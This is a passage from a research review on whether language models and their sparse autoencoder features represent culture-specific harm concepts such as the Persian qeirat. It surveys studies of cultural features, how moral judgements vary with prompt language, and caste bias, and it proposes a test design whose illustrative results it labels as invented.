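Zou, Jiao and Hu (2026), in *Deciphering Cultural Representations in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for cultural features in public SAEs for Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. They used 1,500 questions about values, attitudes, etiquette and everyday life for each of 14 cultures, including those of Iran, Ethiopia, Assam and Northern Nigeria. A typical question is "What is the most famous traditional sport in Iran?"

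The team gave each feature *s* two scores for each culture *C*. The first compares its average activation μ on questions about that culture with its average on questions about the other 13. The second compares questions that name the country with the same questions without the name:

$$\nu_s^C = \mu_s^C - \frac{1}{13}\sum_{I \neq C} \mu_s^I, \qquad \Delta_s^C = \mu_s^C - \mu_s^{\text{no country}}$$

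A feature counts as cultural if both scores are high. Suppose a feature responds only to the word "Iran". Its average activation might be 12 on questions that name Iran, 1 on questions about other countries and 0.5 on questions that name no country. Its scores would be the differences, 11 and 11.5, so it would easily count as cultural.

Suppose another feature represents qeirat and responds to questions about a man who defends his sister from an insult. It would be about equally active whether or not the question mentioned Iran, so its second score would be close to zero. The procedure would therefore reject a feature that represents a norm unless a country's name also activated it.

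Zou and colleagues argue that their features represent abstract cultural concepts rather than words, because the same features responded to paraphrases and to different types of question. In the last layers, ordinary questions and fill-in-the-blank sentences about the same culture shared about 25% of their top features, compared with less than 10% for different cultures. However, the example paraphrases all keep the name of the country, so they rule out a feature for the phrase "most famous" but not one for the word "Iran".

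The team then removed ten of a culture's features from layer 23 of Gemma and tested it on multiple-choice questions with four options. Accuracy fell from 57% to 31%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Removing ten random features made little difference. This is good evidence that the model uses the culture's features to answer, but we would expect a similar drop if those features only represented countries. Without a representation of which country the question is about, the model couldn't choose between silat and wrestling as a national sport, even if its information about both sports were intact.

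In a further experiment, the team strengthened the features rather than removing them, which raised Gemma's accuracy on questions about Iran from 54% to 68%. Prompting the model to take the culture into account instead raised it to 64%. Across the eight cultures in this experiment, doing both was not consistently better than strengthening the features alone. Zou and colleagues infer that the features carry largely the same signal as the prompt. This fits the idea that the features indicate which country to consider, while the knowledge about that country may be stored elsewhere. The team also acknowledges that, because its material was mostly in English, the features it found may reflect Western ideas of these cultures.

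### Cuisine, government and sanctions

In *Steering LLMs for Culturally Localized Generation*, Khanuja, Liu and colleagues (2026) show more clearly what the features for a country respond to. They used 4,334 statements about 22 countries and selected the SAE features whose activity revealed most about which country a statement described. They then looked up the published labels of these features in Gemma-2-9B.

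Neighbouring countries often had features in common. Greece, Italy, Spain and Turkey shared one for olives and olive oil, and 18 of the 22 countries shared one for tea. Features that stood out for a single country covered Indian cuisine and institutions, Japanese government, and sanctions against Russia. In early layers, the features mostly responded to words such as "Indian".

These labels describe topics that come up when people write about a country, often from outside. Sanctions are a common subject in English news about Russia, but they aren't a Russian concept of injury or offence. None of the features Khanuja and colleagues describe represents a norm about how people should treat one another. This is partly because their source material consists of short facts about national customs and products. Iran was not among the 22 countries.

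The same features can show which country a model defaults to when a prompt doesn't name one. Khanuja and colleagues gave Gemma creative-writing prompts that named no country. The features active on its answers most resembled those for the United States in 33% of cases and those for the United Kingdom in 27%. An even spread over the 22 countries would have given each under 5%. This shows a preference for Anglophone settings and subjects, but not necessarily for Anglophone norms. The model could set a story in Ohio and still treat an insult to someone's sister as seriously as an Iranian would.

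### Norms in 75 countries

Arif, Danisman and colleagues (2026) studied norms directly in *The Culture Within*. They produced 9,261 scenarios in English from published profiles of 75 countries. In one, a colleague in Thailand presents a project plan with several errors. According to the Thai profile, people generally avoid direct criticism, so the appropriate answer is to point out the errors indirectly. This norm is close to the idea of saving face.

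The team asked Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-3.5-27B for advice about each scenario. When the prompt didn't name a country, the advice matched the local norm 22–26 percentage points more often for five English-speaking countries than for the other 70. Naming the country reduced the gap to 7–9 points. Naming the United States also changed the models' activations less than naming any other country. So the models default to Anglophone norms as well as Anglophone settings, but they can apply many other norms when the prompt names the country.

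This helps explain the earlier results. A feature that represents Thailand could make a model advise indirect criticism without representing anything about criticism. Removing the feature would then make the advice worse and strengthening it would make the advice better, just as if the feature represented the norm of indirect criticism. To tell the two apart, researchers would have to test whether the feature is also active on a story about a tactful colleague that doesn't indicate where it takes place.

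Arif and colleagues also tested what happens when a prompt states a false norm, such as that Thais generally criticise others directly. The models usually accepted it, even when they had given the right advice without it. To see whether SAE features could predict when a model would resist, the team used a score that is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect prediction:

| Model | Best single feature | All active features | Full activation |
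|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.78 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Qwen-3.5-27B | 0.83 to 0.87 | not reported | 0.91 to 0.92 |

Qwen's best feature wasn't specific to any country or norm. It was active on 60% of prompts with a false norm and 19% of prompts with a true one. When the norm was true, the feature was active more often if the model was about to give the wrong advice. It therefore seems to signal that the model will depart from the prompt's claim, whether or not the claim is correct, rather than to encode cultural knowledge. Switching it on raised the share of answers that resisted a false norm only from 46.2% to 49.5%, and switching it off changed nothing.

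### Local harm concepts and the reconstruction error

None of these studies has found a local harm concept among a model's language-specific features, but none set out to find one. Those that searched by language looked for features active throughout a language, and those that searched by culture compared countries or whole collections of text. No team took one concept, such as qeirat, collected native text about it and checked which features responded.

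The concept might also be in the part of the activation that the SAE fails to reproduce. Arif and colleagues found some evidence that SAEs can lose cultural information this way. In Llama and Gemma, the full activation predicted resistance to false norms better than all the active features together. Part of the difference could come from how the team trained its classifiers, but the SAEs were also inaccurate. In almost every layer, their reconstruction error was larger than the variation in activations between prompts.

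An error of that size can erase the distinctions that matter for a local concept. Suppose a man in a Persian story hears someone insult his sister. A second story is identical except that the insult is aimed at a stranger. If the model's activations for the two stories are 2 units apart and the error on each is 3 units long, the SAE may represent both with the same features. A list of Persian-specific features would then contain nothing for qeirat, even though the model represents the two insults differently.

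## How model judgements change with the language of the prompt

A model may still act on a distinction that an SAE loses, such as the one between insulting a man's sister and insulting a stranger. The model's answers are therefore useful evidence about its concepts, and researchers can collect answers even from models whose activations they can't inspect. This evidence is indirect, though, because an answer also depends on how well the model processes the language, which country it assumes and what the prompt tells it to do.

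### Moral judgements in six languages

In *One Model, Many Morals*, Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025) put moral questions to 13 open-weight models with 2 to 70 billion parameters. They prompted the models in Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Russian and Spanish, and asked them to reason step by step in the language of the prompt before deciding.

The team compared the models' decisions with human judgements in four datasets. English speakers had judged the scenarios in two of them, and Chinese speakers those in a third, CMoralEval. The team machine-translated all three into the other languages. The fourth, UNIMORAL, needed no translation because people had supplied and judged its dilemmas independently in each language.

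On CMoralEval, models agreed with the Chinese judges most often when prompted in Russian, with an F1 score of 0.51, and English prompts also did better than Chinese ones. If a prompt's language brought in the norms of its speakers, Chinese prompts should have done best there. English prompts did best on everything judged by English speakers. They also did best on UNIMORAL, with 0.75, against 0.63 in Spanish, 0.62 in Chinese, 0.57 in Russian, 0.47 in Arabic and 0.32 in Hindi. Farid and colleagues conclude that neither translation nor the origin of the judgements can fully explain the advantage of English.

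Some of these scores are too low to be good evidence about norms. The study turned CMoralEval into a yes-or-no task, so guessing would score about 0.5 if the two answers were equally common, and the score in the best language was barely higher. On UNIMORAL, a model that always gave the same answer when choosing between two actions would score about 0.33, very close to the result in Hindi. Many models may have failed at the task in Hindi, for example by repeating one answer or giving none that a program could read. In the Qwen family, scores rose most with model size in Arabic and Hindi, which also suggests a coverage effect.

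### Different verdicts with similar reasons

The models' verdicts often changed with the language of the prompt. On the scenarios of English origin, for example, the English and Chinese verdicts differed about 21% of the time. To see whether the reasoning changed too, Farid and colleagues used Llama-3.3-70B to rate how much Qwen3.5-27B's explanations drew on each of ten ethical theories. Utilitarianism, which judges acts by their consequences for everyone's well-being, was the most prominent theory in five of the six languages, while duty-based ethics came first in Hindi. An expert who rated 40 of the explanations in English and Hindi mostly agreed with Llama's ratings.

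This similarity is weaker evidence of a shared morality than it seems. Many of the prompts specified which kind of ethics to apply. One Hindi prompt, for instance, began by describing the model as an expert in utilitarian ethics. The ten theories also come largely from Western philosophy, so an explanation based on face or qeirat would have had to count as care ethics, duty or another of the ten.

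The team also looked at how moral values relate to the models' choices on UNIMORAL, using questionnaire answers from the people who had judged the dilemmas. No moral foundation significantly predicted the models' choices in Arabic, Chinese or Hindi, and care wasn't a significant predictor in any of the six languages. With only 194 dilemmas per language, the analysis could easily have missed moderate effects.

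The training text of one model, OLMo-2-32B, is public, so the researchers could search it for phrases from the model's answers. Only about 3% of the words in its English answers were part of a matching passage, and overlap was similarly low in the other languages, so the model was not simply copying moral verdicts. Most matching pages were in the language of the answer, which is to be expected, since a Russian phrase will rarely occur on an English page.

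### Story language and reasoning language

A model given a story in Chinese usually reasons in Chinese too, so changing the language of the prompt changes two things at once. In *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language*, Li, Kang and De Bie (2026) varied the story language and the reasoning language separately. They used 847 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and 1,048 dilemmas adapted from CMoralEval, all in both English and Chinese. Nine models judged the stories in all four combinations of story and reasoning language.

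In one Reddit post, a couple has taken in the wife's sister and her husband, who lost their flat because of their child's medical debts. The guests shower together, and the hosts ask them to stop. When all the text was in English, the model blamed the hosts for imposing a needless rule on people under stress. When it was all in Chinese, the model sided with the hosts and explained that sharing a shower can be awkward "in Chinese family culture". Nothing in the original story places the family in China. The model seems to have inferred the country from the language and applied what it had learned about that country.

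To measure the two effects, let *Y*(*s*, *r*) be the percentage of stories in which a model blames the narrator when the story is in language *s* and the reasoning in language *r*. The effect of the reasoning language is the average change when only *r* changes:

$$\Delta_{\text{reasoning}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big(|Y(\text{en},\text{zh})-Y(\text{en},\text{en})| + |Y(\text{zh},\text{zh})-Y(\text{zh},\text{en})|\Big)$$

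The effect of the story language is the same calculation with the roles of *s* and *r* exchanged. Ernie, a model from the Chinese company Baidu, had the following rates on the Reddit posts:

| | Told to reason in English | Told to reason in Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| English story | 54.9% | 33.7% |
| Chinese story | 57.4% | 30.9% |

Changing its reasoning language has an average effect of (21.2 + 26.5)/2, or about 24 points, and changing the story language has an average effect of (2.5 + 2.8)/2, or less than 3. Across the nine models, Li and colleagues report average effects of 7.2 points for reasoning language and 3.5 for story language on the Reddit posts, and 6.9 and 3.3 on the Chinese dilemmas. They describe this as twice the variance, although the figures are average shifts. The ratios calculated from their published rates for each model are somewhat different, about 1.6 and 3, but reasoning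 language still has the larger effect in both datasets.

The reasoning language's larger effect largely disappears when we count individual verdicts. On the Reddit posts, changing either the story language or the reasoning language reversed about 18% of verdicts on average. On the Chinese dilemmas, changing the story language reversed 16%, and changing the reasoning language reversed 13%. Reasoning in Chinese mostly made models more lenient, so its effects on the overall rate of blame added up, whereas changing the story language moved verdicts in both directions and the changes partly cancelled out. Individual verdicts matter more for a local harm concept, because a model could become harsher about insults to a sister and milder about blunt criticism without any change in its overall rate of blame.

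It is also unclear whether the language of the reasoning caused the shift. The instruction for English was "You are a native English speaker who thinks exclusively in English", which assigns an identity as well as a language. Ernie often ignored the part about language. Given the Chinese dilemmas in Chinese, it apparently never reasoned in English when told to, yet it blamed the narrator in 44% of cases under that instruction and in 32% when told to reason in Chinese. The assigned identity alone may therefore have changed its verdicts. In the six models that followed the instruction over 90% of the time, the language of the reasoning had about 1.5 times as large an effect as the language of the story. Reasoning in Chinese also used about a quarter as many characters, so models may have considered fewer objections.

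### Leniency and moral priorities

Li and colleagues then asked whether models had different priorities in the two languages or only a different level of severity. Five language models rated how prominent each of six moral foundations was in every story. The team used these ratings to predict a model's verdicts:

$$\log\frac{P(\text{blame})}{1-P(\text{blame})} = \beta_0 + \sum_{d} \beta_d\, m_d$$

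Here *m_d* is the rating for foundation *d*, *β_d* measures how much that foundation affects the verdict, and the constant *β*₀ is the model's general severity. Li and colleagues describe the difference between languages as "calibration drift, not value drift", because the constant changed considerably while the foundations kept nearly the same order of importance, with an average rank correlation of 0.88. The models were more lenient in Chinese.

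This finding is hard to reconcile with that of Buchtel and colleagues, who found that Chinese speakers' use of *bu daode* depended much more on incivility than on harm. If models followed Chinese speakers, their priorities should have changed with the language. However, none of the six foundations measures incivility, so the results might not have shown a shift from harm towards incivility. Purity, perhaps the closest foundation, was also the one on which the raters agreed least. The models were also deciding whether somebody had behaved badly, not whether an act was *bu daode*.

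### Caste stereotypes in English and Konkani

Both studies compared languages that are widely used online. Konkani, the official language of the Indian state of Goa, has far fewer speakers and little digital text. *AmchiBias* (Barbosa, Padó and Weeber, 2026) tested whether five models associate Goan groups with local stereotypes in English and in Konkani. The models are encoders, which predict hidden words in a sentence and don't chat.

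The test has 313 pairs of sentences, 101 of them about caste. The sentences in a pair differ only in the group they name. For example, "Many Chardo own ancestral houses" fits a Goan stereotype about a landowning caste, and "Many Gaudas own ancestral houses" does not. A model's score is the percentage of pairs in which it assigns a higher probability to the stereotypical sentence, so 50% means no preference. GPT-4o-mini generated the stereotypes and the English sentences, and three Goans checked that the stereotypes were real. The researchers then translated the sentences by machine, and a native speaker corrected the Konkani.

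The last column of the table gives the results of a language check, which measured how often a model preferred a meaningful Konkani sentence to a meaningless one.

| Model | Caste score, English | Caste score, Konkani | Konkani language check |
|---|---|---|---|
| mBERT | 54.5% | 55.4% | 43.5% |
| XLM-RoBERTa | 60.4% | 62.4% | 52.7% |
| MuRIL | 67.3% | 51.5% | 79.9% |
| IndicBERT-v1 | 53.5% | 43.6% | 83.1% |
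| IndicBERT-v2 | 60.4% | 44.6% | 91.4% |

In English, all five scores were above 50%, three of them significantly. The average fell from 59.2% in English to 51.5% in Konkani, entirely because of the three models built for Indian languages. With 101 pairs, each score has a margin of error of about ten points, so the two Konkani scores below 50% aren't evidence of a reversed stereotype.

Barbosa and colleagues suggest that Konkani writers use local caste terms, such as *Bamon* for Brahmin and *Chardo* for a Goan caste similar to the Kshatriyas, whereas the Indian models mostly learned the names used across India. But many of the English sentences contain the same local names, so the explanation works only if the models recognise these names less well in Konkani's Devanagari script than in Latin letters. This is plausible but untested.

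A competing explanation is that the models have learned too little Konkani. This fits mBERT and XLM-RoBERTa, which couldn't tell meaningful Konkani sentences from meaningless ones, although XLM-RoBERTa still preferred the caste stereotypes. It fits IndicBERT-v2 much less well, because that model passed the language check easily and showed no caste preference. Barbosa and colleagues therefore think the Indian models lack knowledge of Goan culture rather than of the language. But the check is fairly easy. A model can pass it on a sentence about houses even if *Chardo* was too rare in its training text for it to learn any associations with the word. MuRIL's documented Konkani training text had fewer than 39,000 words, about half the length of a novel. To separate the explanations, researchers would need to test the models on equally rare Konkani words unrelated to caste.

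Even in English, the models scored higher for groups known throughout India, such as Kshatriyas or Muslims, than for groups known mainly in Goa, such as the Render, who tap palm trees for toddy. Across all topics, the gap was 16 points for MuRIL and 20 for IndicBERT-v2.

### Caste without the word

A chatbot may avoid caste stereotypes when a question names a caste but not when it only hints at one. In *ImplicitBBQ*, Vedula, Anghan and colleagues (2026) tested this in English with 11 models. Their prompts describe two people through customs or circumstances and then ask a question that the text doesn't answer, so the correct answer is "unknown". Here is an invented example: "Person A wears a janeu. Person B has a merchant family background. Both took an exam. Who did well?" A janeu is a sacred thread that Brahmin men traditionally wear.

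The bias score takes into account both how often a model guesses and how one-sided its guesses are:

$$S = (1-A)\left(2\,\frac{N_{\text{stereotype}}}{N_{\text{guesses}}}-1\right)$$

*A* is the share of "unknown" answers. Suppose a model answers "unknown" to 20 of 100 questions, follows the stereotype in 70 and goes against it in 10. Its score is 0.8 × (2 × 70/80 − 1), or 0.6.

That was also the average caste score of the eight open-weight models, whose scores ranged from 0.49 to 0.71. Their averages were 0.43 for wealth and social class, 0.30 for age, 0.15 for region and 0.11 for religion. Showing the models five worked examples reduced the bias to almost nothing for most topics, but the caste score was still 0.23. Among the closed models, which were tested on a smaller set of questions, Claude 4.5 Haiku scored 0.23 on caste and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.15.

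The only hint for Dalits is "is outcast", and the English word is already negative, so a model that knew nothing about caste might still connect an outcast with failure or crime. The hint about a merchant family also suggests money in any country. The janeu is better evidence, because English speakers who don't know the custom would learn nothing about a person's status from it. Ten annotators in India helped confirm what the caste hints signalled. Questions that use only hints like the janeu would better measure what models know about caste.

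### Local concepts in English text

The caste results make it hard to equate English text with Anglophone norms. Caste is not an institution of English-speaking Western societies, yet all five encoder models leaned towards Goan caste stereotypes in English, and the chat models responded to hints about caste. Indians publish newspapers, novels, court judgments and social media arguments in English, so a model can learn about caste without being trained on Hindi or Konkani text. An SAE trained on English text might also contain a caste feature, which a search limited to features specific to Indian languages would miss.

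A model may learn a one-sided view this way. For *How Deep Is Representational Bias in LLMs?* (2025), Seth, Choudhary and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, now an old model, write 7,200 stories in English about births, weddings and deaths in four Indian states. The stories heavily over-represented Hindus and dominant castes compared with the census. Asking for "another" or "a different" story had limited and inconsistent effects.

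The bias tests show that models connect certain signs with caste rank, but they don't test whether models recognise the humiliation of being ranked. A model that has learned a caste stereotype might predict that the man with the janeu did better in the exam and still fail to identify the harm when a landlord asks a caller's surname and whether her family cooks meat.

### The culture a model assumes

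An English prompt may fail to bring out a local concept because the model defaults to an American or British setting. When Khanuja and colleagues gave Gemma-2-9B creative-writing prompts that named no country, the combined share of American and British settings was 60%. It fell only to 35% when the prompts stated that the user came from one of 22 countries.

The model often contained more local knowledge than its output showed. Khanuja and colleagues strengthened the features associated with a country while leaving the country out of the prompt. In 48% of comparisons, two language models acting as judges rated the resulting text more faithful to the culture than text from a prompt that named the country, and in 24% they rated it less faithful. The benefit was large for Thailand, with 19 wins and 3 losses in 25 comparisons, but Egypt had 5 wins and 11 losses. These results concern settings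 and customs in fiction, not judgements about harm. Still, a model that leaves qeirat out of its answer to an English question about an insulted sister may represent the concept but answer as if the family were American.

### From answers to features

When a model uses a local concept correctly where general knowledge of English wouldn't be enough, it has learned at least part of that concept. Its answers don't show whether it has a separate feature for the concept or combines other features, or whether it uses the same features across languages.

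Different internal arrangements can produce identical answers. For example, a model might condemn an act when its "wrongness" exceeds a threshold. In one version, a shared feature gives the act a value of 0.6 in both languages, but the threshold is 0.5 in English and 0.7 in Chinese. In another, separate English and Chinese features give the act values of 0.6 and 0.4, and the threshold is 0.5 in both languages. Both versions condemn the act in English and excuse it in Chinese. The calibration drift that Li and colleagues describe resembles the first version, but separate features with similar priorities would also fit their data.

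Agreement between languages is just as ambiguous, because comparing verdicts alone can hide differences in the reasons for them. In one scenario from Farid and colleagues' study, a person stopped exercising with a trainer because the trainer was taking a break after overworking. The same model accepted this as a good reason in both English and Russian, but its English explanation mentioned the trainer's overwork, while its Russian one suggested that she might be bad at her job.

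Written reasoning helps detect such cases, but it isn't a record of the model's internal computation. Li and colleagues compared pairs of answers to the same story, one with English reasoning and one with Chinese. The verdicts differed in 19% of all pairs and in 3% of the pairs whose reasoning and explanations were most alike, so something other than the stated reasons must sometimes affect the verdict.

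Models can also learn associations that appear in their answers to only some prompts. In an example from Vedula and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B declined to answer when a question described somebody as Muslim or named him Mohammed, but gave a stereotypical answer when the question described a person who prays five times a day. A researcher who tried only the first two versions might have concluded that the model hadn't learned the stereotype.

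## How to test whether a local harm concept is missing

A model may represent qeirat by combining shared features, such as those for family, protection, intrusion and shame, so a researcher who finds no single feature for it can't conclude from this alone that the concept is missing.

### Local concepts built from shared elements

This objection fits Wierzbicka's theory, which explains every other word using very simple meanings that all languages share, as in her definition of "fair". She and the linguist Cliff Goddard call these meanings semantic primes. *Language Makes a Difference* (Peeters, 2020) lists 65 primes, including "someone", "bad", "know", "want" and "because". An explanation of a word in primes is called an explication.

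Peeters compares explications of three words that English speakers might all translate as "shame". In Goddard's explication of "ashamed", a person feels bad because they think that people could find out something bad about them and would then have to think badly of them, which they don't want. In Jean Harkins's explication of "shame" in the Aboriginal English of the Alice Springs area in central Australia, a person thinks that being where they are is bad and that something bad could happen because of it. People typically think this near people or places they should avoid, or where they don't know the rules. In Bislama, a creole of Vanuatu, Carsten Levisen explicates *sem* as the feeling of someone who did something in a place where others now know about it and may speak badly of them, and who wants to be somewhere else for a while.

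The three explications use many of the same primes, but they seem to cover different events:

| Event | English "ashamed" | Aboriginal English "shame" | Bislama *sem* |
|---|---|---|---|
| A woman once stole money in another town, and nobody here knows | yes | no | no |
| A visitor finds herself among elders she should avoid | no | yes | no |
| A man stole from a neighbour, and the whole village knows | yes | possibly | yes |

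A model could have features for all the elements of a concept and still draw its boundary in the wrong place. A combination of features should count as the concept only if it gives the right answer in cases the researcher didn't use to find it. Suppose features for insults, family and anger together pick out stories about an insulted sister. The same combination would miss a partner's affair, in which nobody insults anyone. It would also wrongly include a brother and sister who shout insults at each other over a broken phone.

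Azita Afrashi and Mortaza Taheri Ardali published an explication of qeirat in Persian in 2012, which NSM Approach classes as an approximate application of the method. An invented explication for the insulted sister might read: someone did something bad to this person; this person is like a part of me; when something like this happens, I have to do something; if I don't, people can think something bad about me.

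This example also shows why the theory only partly supports the objection. Goddard (2002), in *The Search for the Shared Semantic Core of All Languages*, stresses that explications are short texts, not bundles of semantic features, so it matters who did what to whom. "A stranger insulted his sister" and "he insulted a stranger's sister" contain the same elements, but only the first describes a violation of his qeirat. An SAE rebuilds an activation by adding features together, and their order makes no difference. The sum can distinguish the two sentences only if some feature already represents a relation, such as "insult to the main character's relative".

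The theory is also disputed. *Culture, words and understanding*, a critique of Goddard's comparison of English and Malay words for surprise, argues that a universal word list can't explain such words and that the method misses how people use emotion words in conversation. The theory is about how people can explain words, and it doesn't imply that a neural network has a feature for each prime. But the combination objection doesn't depend on the theory, because it requires only that some set of shared features match the concept's boundary.

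### Features that a search overlooks

Even when an SAE has a good feature for a concept, the usual search may not find it. Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, looked for features in Google's Gemma 2 that show whether the model can answer a question from the information it has. They chose features using 2,000 questions about short passages, half of them unanswerable, and compared these features with probes, simple classifiers trained on the full activation.

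On new questions of the same kind, the best features were right about 80% of the time and the probes about 90%. The probes' advantage did not reliably carry over to other kinds of question. Both methods did well on equations with or without unknown variables, at least in the later of the two layers tested. On questions about the ages of real and made-up celebrities, the probe did badly, while a few features did fairly well. The features did poorly on yes-or-no questions.

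In the earlier layer, the dictionary contained good features for the equations, the celebrities and the yes-or-no questions, but the search on short passages had not selected them. Using several features at once improved the results on familiar questions, but did no better than the best single feature on other kinds.

All the questions were in English and none concerned morality, but the same thing could easily happen with qeirat. A researcher who selects features using stories about insulted sisters might miss a feature for unfaithful partners. The results are also a reason for caution about the combination objection, because a combination can fit the familiar cases and fail on others.

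Another problem is that SAEs may divide a concept among several features. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied this in *A is for Absorption* using the first letter of a word, which leaves no room for disagreement. In one SAE, the letter L had separate features for upper and lower case. Qeirat might similarly split into features for insults, betrayal and intrusion, none of which would look like qeirat by itself. Chanin and colleagues detect such splits by adding features to a classifier one at a time and looking for a jump in its accuracy.

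Absorption is harder to notice. One feature in Gemma-2-2B seemed to respond to words starting with S, but it was inactive on "short". A feature for the word "short" was active instead and had absorbed part of the direction for the letter S. When the researchers removed that part from the "short" feature, switching the feature off no longer had much effect on the model's ability to name the letter.

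The penalty in the SAE's training explains why this happens. Suppose the direction for "starts with S" is **p** and the direction for "short" is **c**, both of length one and at right angles. The activation for "short" is then **p** + **c**. The SAE can reproduce it perfectly with two features or with one feature that points in the combined direction, and the penalties are

$$\lambda\left(\|\mathbf{p}\|+\|\mathbf{c}\|\right)=2\lambda \qquad\text{and}\qquad \lambda\,\|\mathbf{p}+\mathbf{c}\|=\sqrt{2}\,\lambda\approx 1.41\lambda$$

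Training favours the single feature whenever one concept always occurs with a more general one, because using one feature instead of two lowers the sparsity penalty. Chanin and colleagues confirmed this with artificial data. An SAE recovered four features perfectly when they occurred independently, but absorption appeared when one occurred only with another. They also found absorption in every SAE they tested on real models, including hundreds of public ones. None of these SAEs recognised first letters as well as a probe did.

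The same incentive exists for harm concepts, because every insult to a sister is an insult. A Persian feature for insults to relatives could absorb the general direction for insults, leaving the shared insult feature inactive on these stories. A researcher might conclude that the model doesn't recognise the insult. Switching off the shared feature would be equally misleading, because the Persian feature would still supply the insult direction.

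### Passages for a test of qeirat

A convincing test therefore has to compare the features with the full activation on passages that differ in whether they involve qeirat. Iranians should write the passages in Persian, leaving out the word qeirat so that a classifier can't rely on it. The passages could be modeled on material from a study by Razavi and colleagues. They interviewed 19 Iranians, and had others describe occasions when they felt qeirat and rate how strongly they would feel it in 104 common situations.

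In another of the team's scenarios, a couple has a car accident while one spouse is driving, and the other driver insults and curses at that spouse. A writer could turn this into four versions of one story:

| | The spouse is driving | An unknown taxi driver is driving |
|---|---|---|
| The other driver curses at the person driving | insult to a protected person | insult to a stranger |
| The other driver asks about the insurance | family, but no insult | neither |

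A classifier has to combine the relationship and the insult when the test includes all four versions. If the test included only the two insult versions, the classifier could succeed by detecting the word "spouse". Iranian readers should decide whether each version violates the passenger's qeirat, since some might expect a passenger to defend the taxi driver too.

The test also needs near misses. Bakhtiar's *Emotion concepts in context* found that qeirat clusters with *haya* (self-restraint), *effat* (chastity) and *aberu* (public image) in the Iranian newspaper *Keyhan*. A student caught cheating in an exam loses *aberu*, but nobody has harmed a person under the student's protection. If a classifier for qeirat also flags this story, it is probably detecting something like disgrace in general.

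A bilingual writer should then retell every story in English, keeping the Persian names and the Iranian setting. Comparing the two versions shows which features respond to the same events in both languages. In this test, a feature counts as Persian-specific if it is active on the Persian stories but not on their English versions, regardless of how rare it is in ordinary text.

Finally, the researcher needs a neutral concept for comparison to detect a coverage effect, as with the two Serbian scripts. One candidate is *bajenaq*, the Persian word for the husband of one's wife's sister. Like qeirat, it has no single-word English equivalent, and recognising it depends on a relationship between people. The researcher could pair stories about two men who have married sisters with stories about two men who are neighbours, but would have to check in a large collection of Persian text that stories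 about men who have married sisters are about as rare as stories about qeirat.

### Agreed and disputed stories

To find out whose boundary of harm a feature follows, the researcher needs judgements from English speakers as well. Both groups read the stories in their own language and answer the question "Did anybody wrong the main character?" The researcher also asks the Iranians whether the character would feel qeirat, to check that the first question captures the concept.

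The researcher then selects equal numbers of stories from four groups:

| | English speakers: wronged | English speakers: not wronged |
|---|---|---|
| **Persian speakers: wronged** | agreed | disputed |
| **Persian speakers: not wronged** | disputed | agreed |

The story about the cursed spouse might fall into the upper right group, if English speakers think that only the spouse was wronged. A story about a brother who insists on driving his adult sister home at night might fall into the lower left, if English speakers consider him controlling and Iranians consider him polite.

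With this balance, a feature with exactly the English boundary would score 50% against the Persian judgements, the same as guessing, because it would classify only the agreed stories correctly. If most stories were uncontroversial, the same feature could score well.

### Where the signal is

The researcher trains four classifiers to predict the Persian judgements. One uses the full activation, one only the shared features, one the shared and Persian-specific features, and one only the reconstruction error. All versions of a story must be in the same set, either training or test, since a classifier could otherwise succeed by memorizing the plot. Some tests should leave a whole kind of violation, such as betrayal by a partner, out of the training data to see whether a classifier that works for insults also works for that kind.

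A classifier may score higher simply because it has more inputs. If adding the Persian-specific features raises the score, the researcher should check that adding the same number of randomly chosen features does not.

The probe on the full activation provides another check. Let **w** be its weights, and let Δ stand for the difference between two versions of a story, such as the one with the spouse and the one with the taxi driver. The difference in the probe's score then divides exactly into three parts:

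$$\mathbf{w}\cdot\Delta\mathbf{x} = \sum_{\text{shared}} \Delta f_i\,(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{d}_i) + \sum_{\text{Persian-specific}} \Delta f_i\,(\mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{d}_i) + \mathbf{w}\cdot\Delta(\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}})$$

If the total is 2.0, with 0.3 from the shared features, 1.5 from the Persian-specific features and 0.2 from the error, then most of what the probe uses is in the Persian-specific features. If the contributions are instead 0.2, 0.1 and 1.7, most of it is in the error. Equally accurate probes can divide the total differently, so the researcher should repeat the calculation with several probes.

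The next table shows which results would indicate each case. **All the numbers are invented.** The numbers in all but the last column are percentages of test stories classified correctly, where guessing scores 50. For the last column, the researcher trains a classifier on the shared features using only agreed stories, then measures how often it matches English speakers' judgments on disputed Persian stories.

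| What is the case | Neutral concept, full activation | Qeirat, full activation | Shared features | Shared and Persian-specific | Error | Sides with English speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not missing: shared features combine to represent it | 84 | 86 | 83 | 85 | 60 | 35 |
| Not learned by the model | 84 | 52 | 51 | 52 | 50 | 51 |
| Not extracted by the SAE | 84 | 86 | 55 | 57 | 80 | 52 |
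| Extracted but not shared | 84 | 87 | 56 | 84 | 55 | 50 |
| Shared but with English boundaries | 84 | 56 | 52 | 54 | 51 | 89 |
| No conclusion, because coverage is poor | 57 | 56 | 54 | 55 | 52 | 50 |

The combination objection is right if the shared features alone do almost as well as the full activation. It would be wrong for this model if the full activation scored 86 and the shared features 55, provided the researcher had tried more than one way of combining those features.

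A model that hasn't learned the concept and one that applies English boundaries get similar results in every column but the last. Both fail to predict the Persian judgements, but the second applies a different boundary consistently. Results can also be mixed. If the Persian-specific features raised the score from 52 to 84 and the last column was 89, the model would have both a Persian feature for qeirat and a shared feature with English boundaries.

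Real results would be less clear. With 400 independent test stories, a score near 50 has a margin of error of about five points, and four versions of one story provide less information than four separate stories. A score of 52 for the full activation shows only that this kind of probe failed at the layers tested. Other layers, or direct questions to the model, might still reveal the concept. The feature scores also need to be checked across several SAEs with different seeds and sizes.

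These scores don't measure whether the model uses what the classifiers find. To test that, the researcher could use the judgements that Razavi and colleagues collected from 694 Iranian adults. In the car scenario, the passenger gave the other driver a strong warning, showed sadness, or calmly discussed the repairs. Participants generally saw people who expressed qeirat as warmer but more obstinate. The model could rate the same passengers before and after the researcher switches off the Persian-specific features. If its ratings of the passenger who gives a warning changed much more than its ratings in the stories about *bajenaq*, the researcher could conclude that those features influence how it judges qeirat.

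### When Persian speakers disagree

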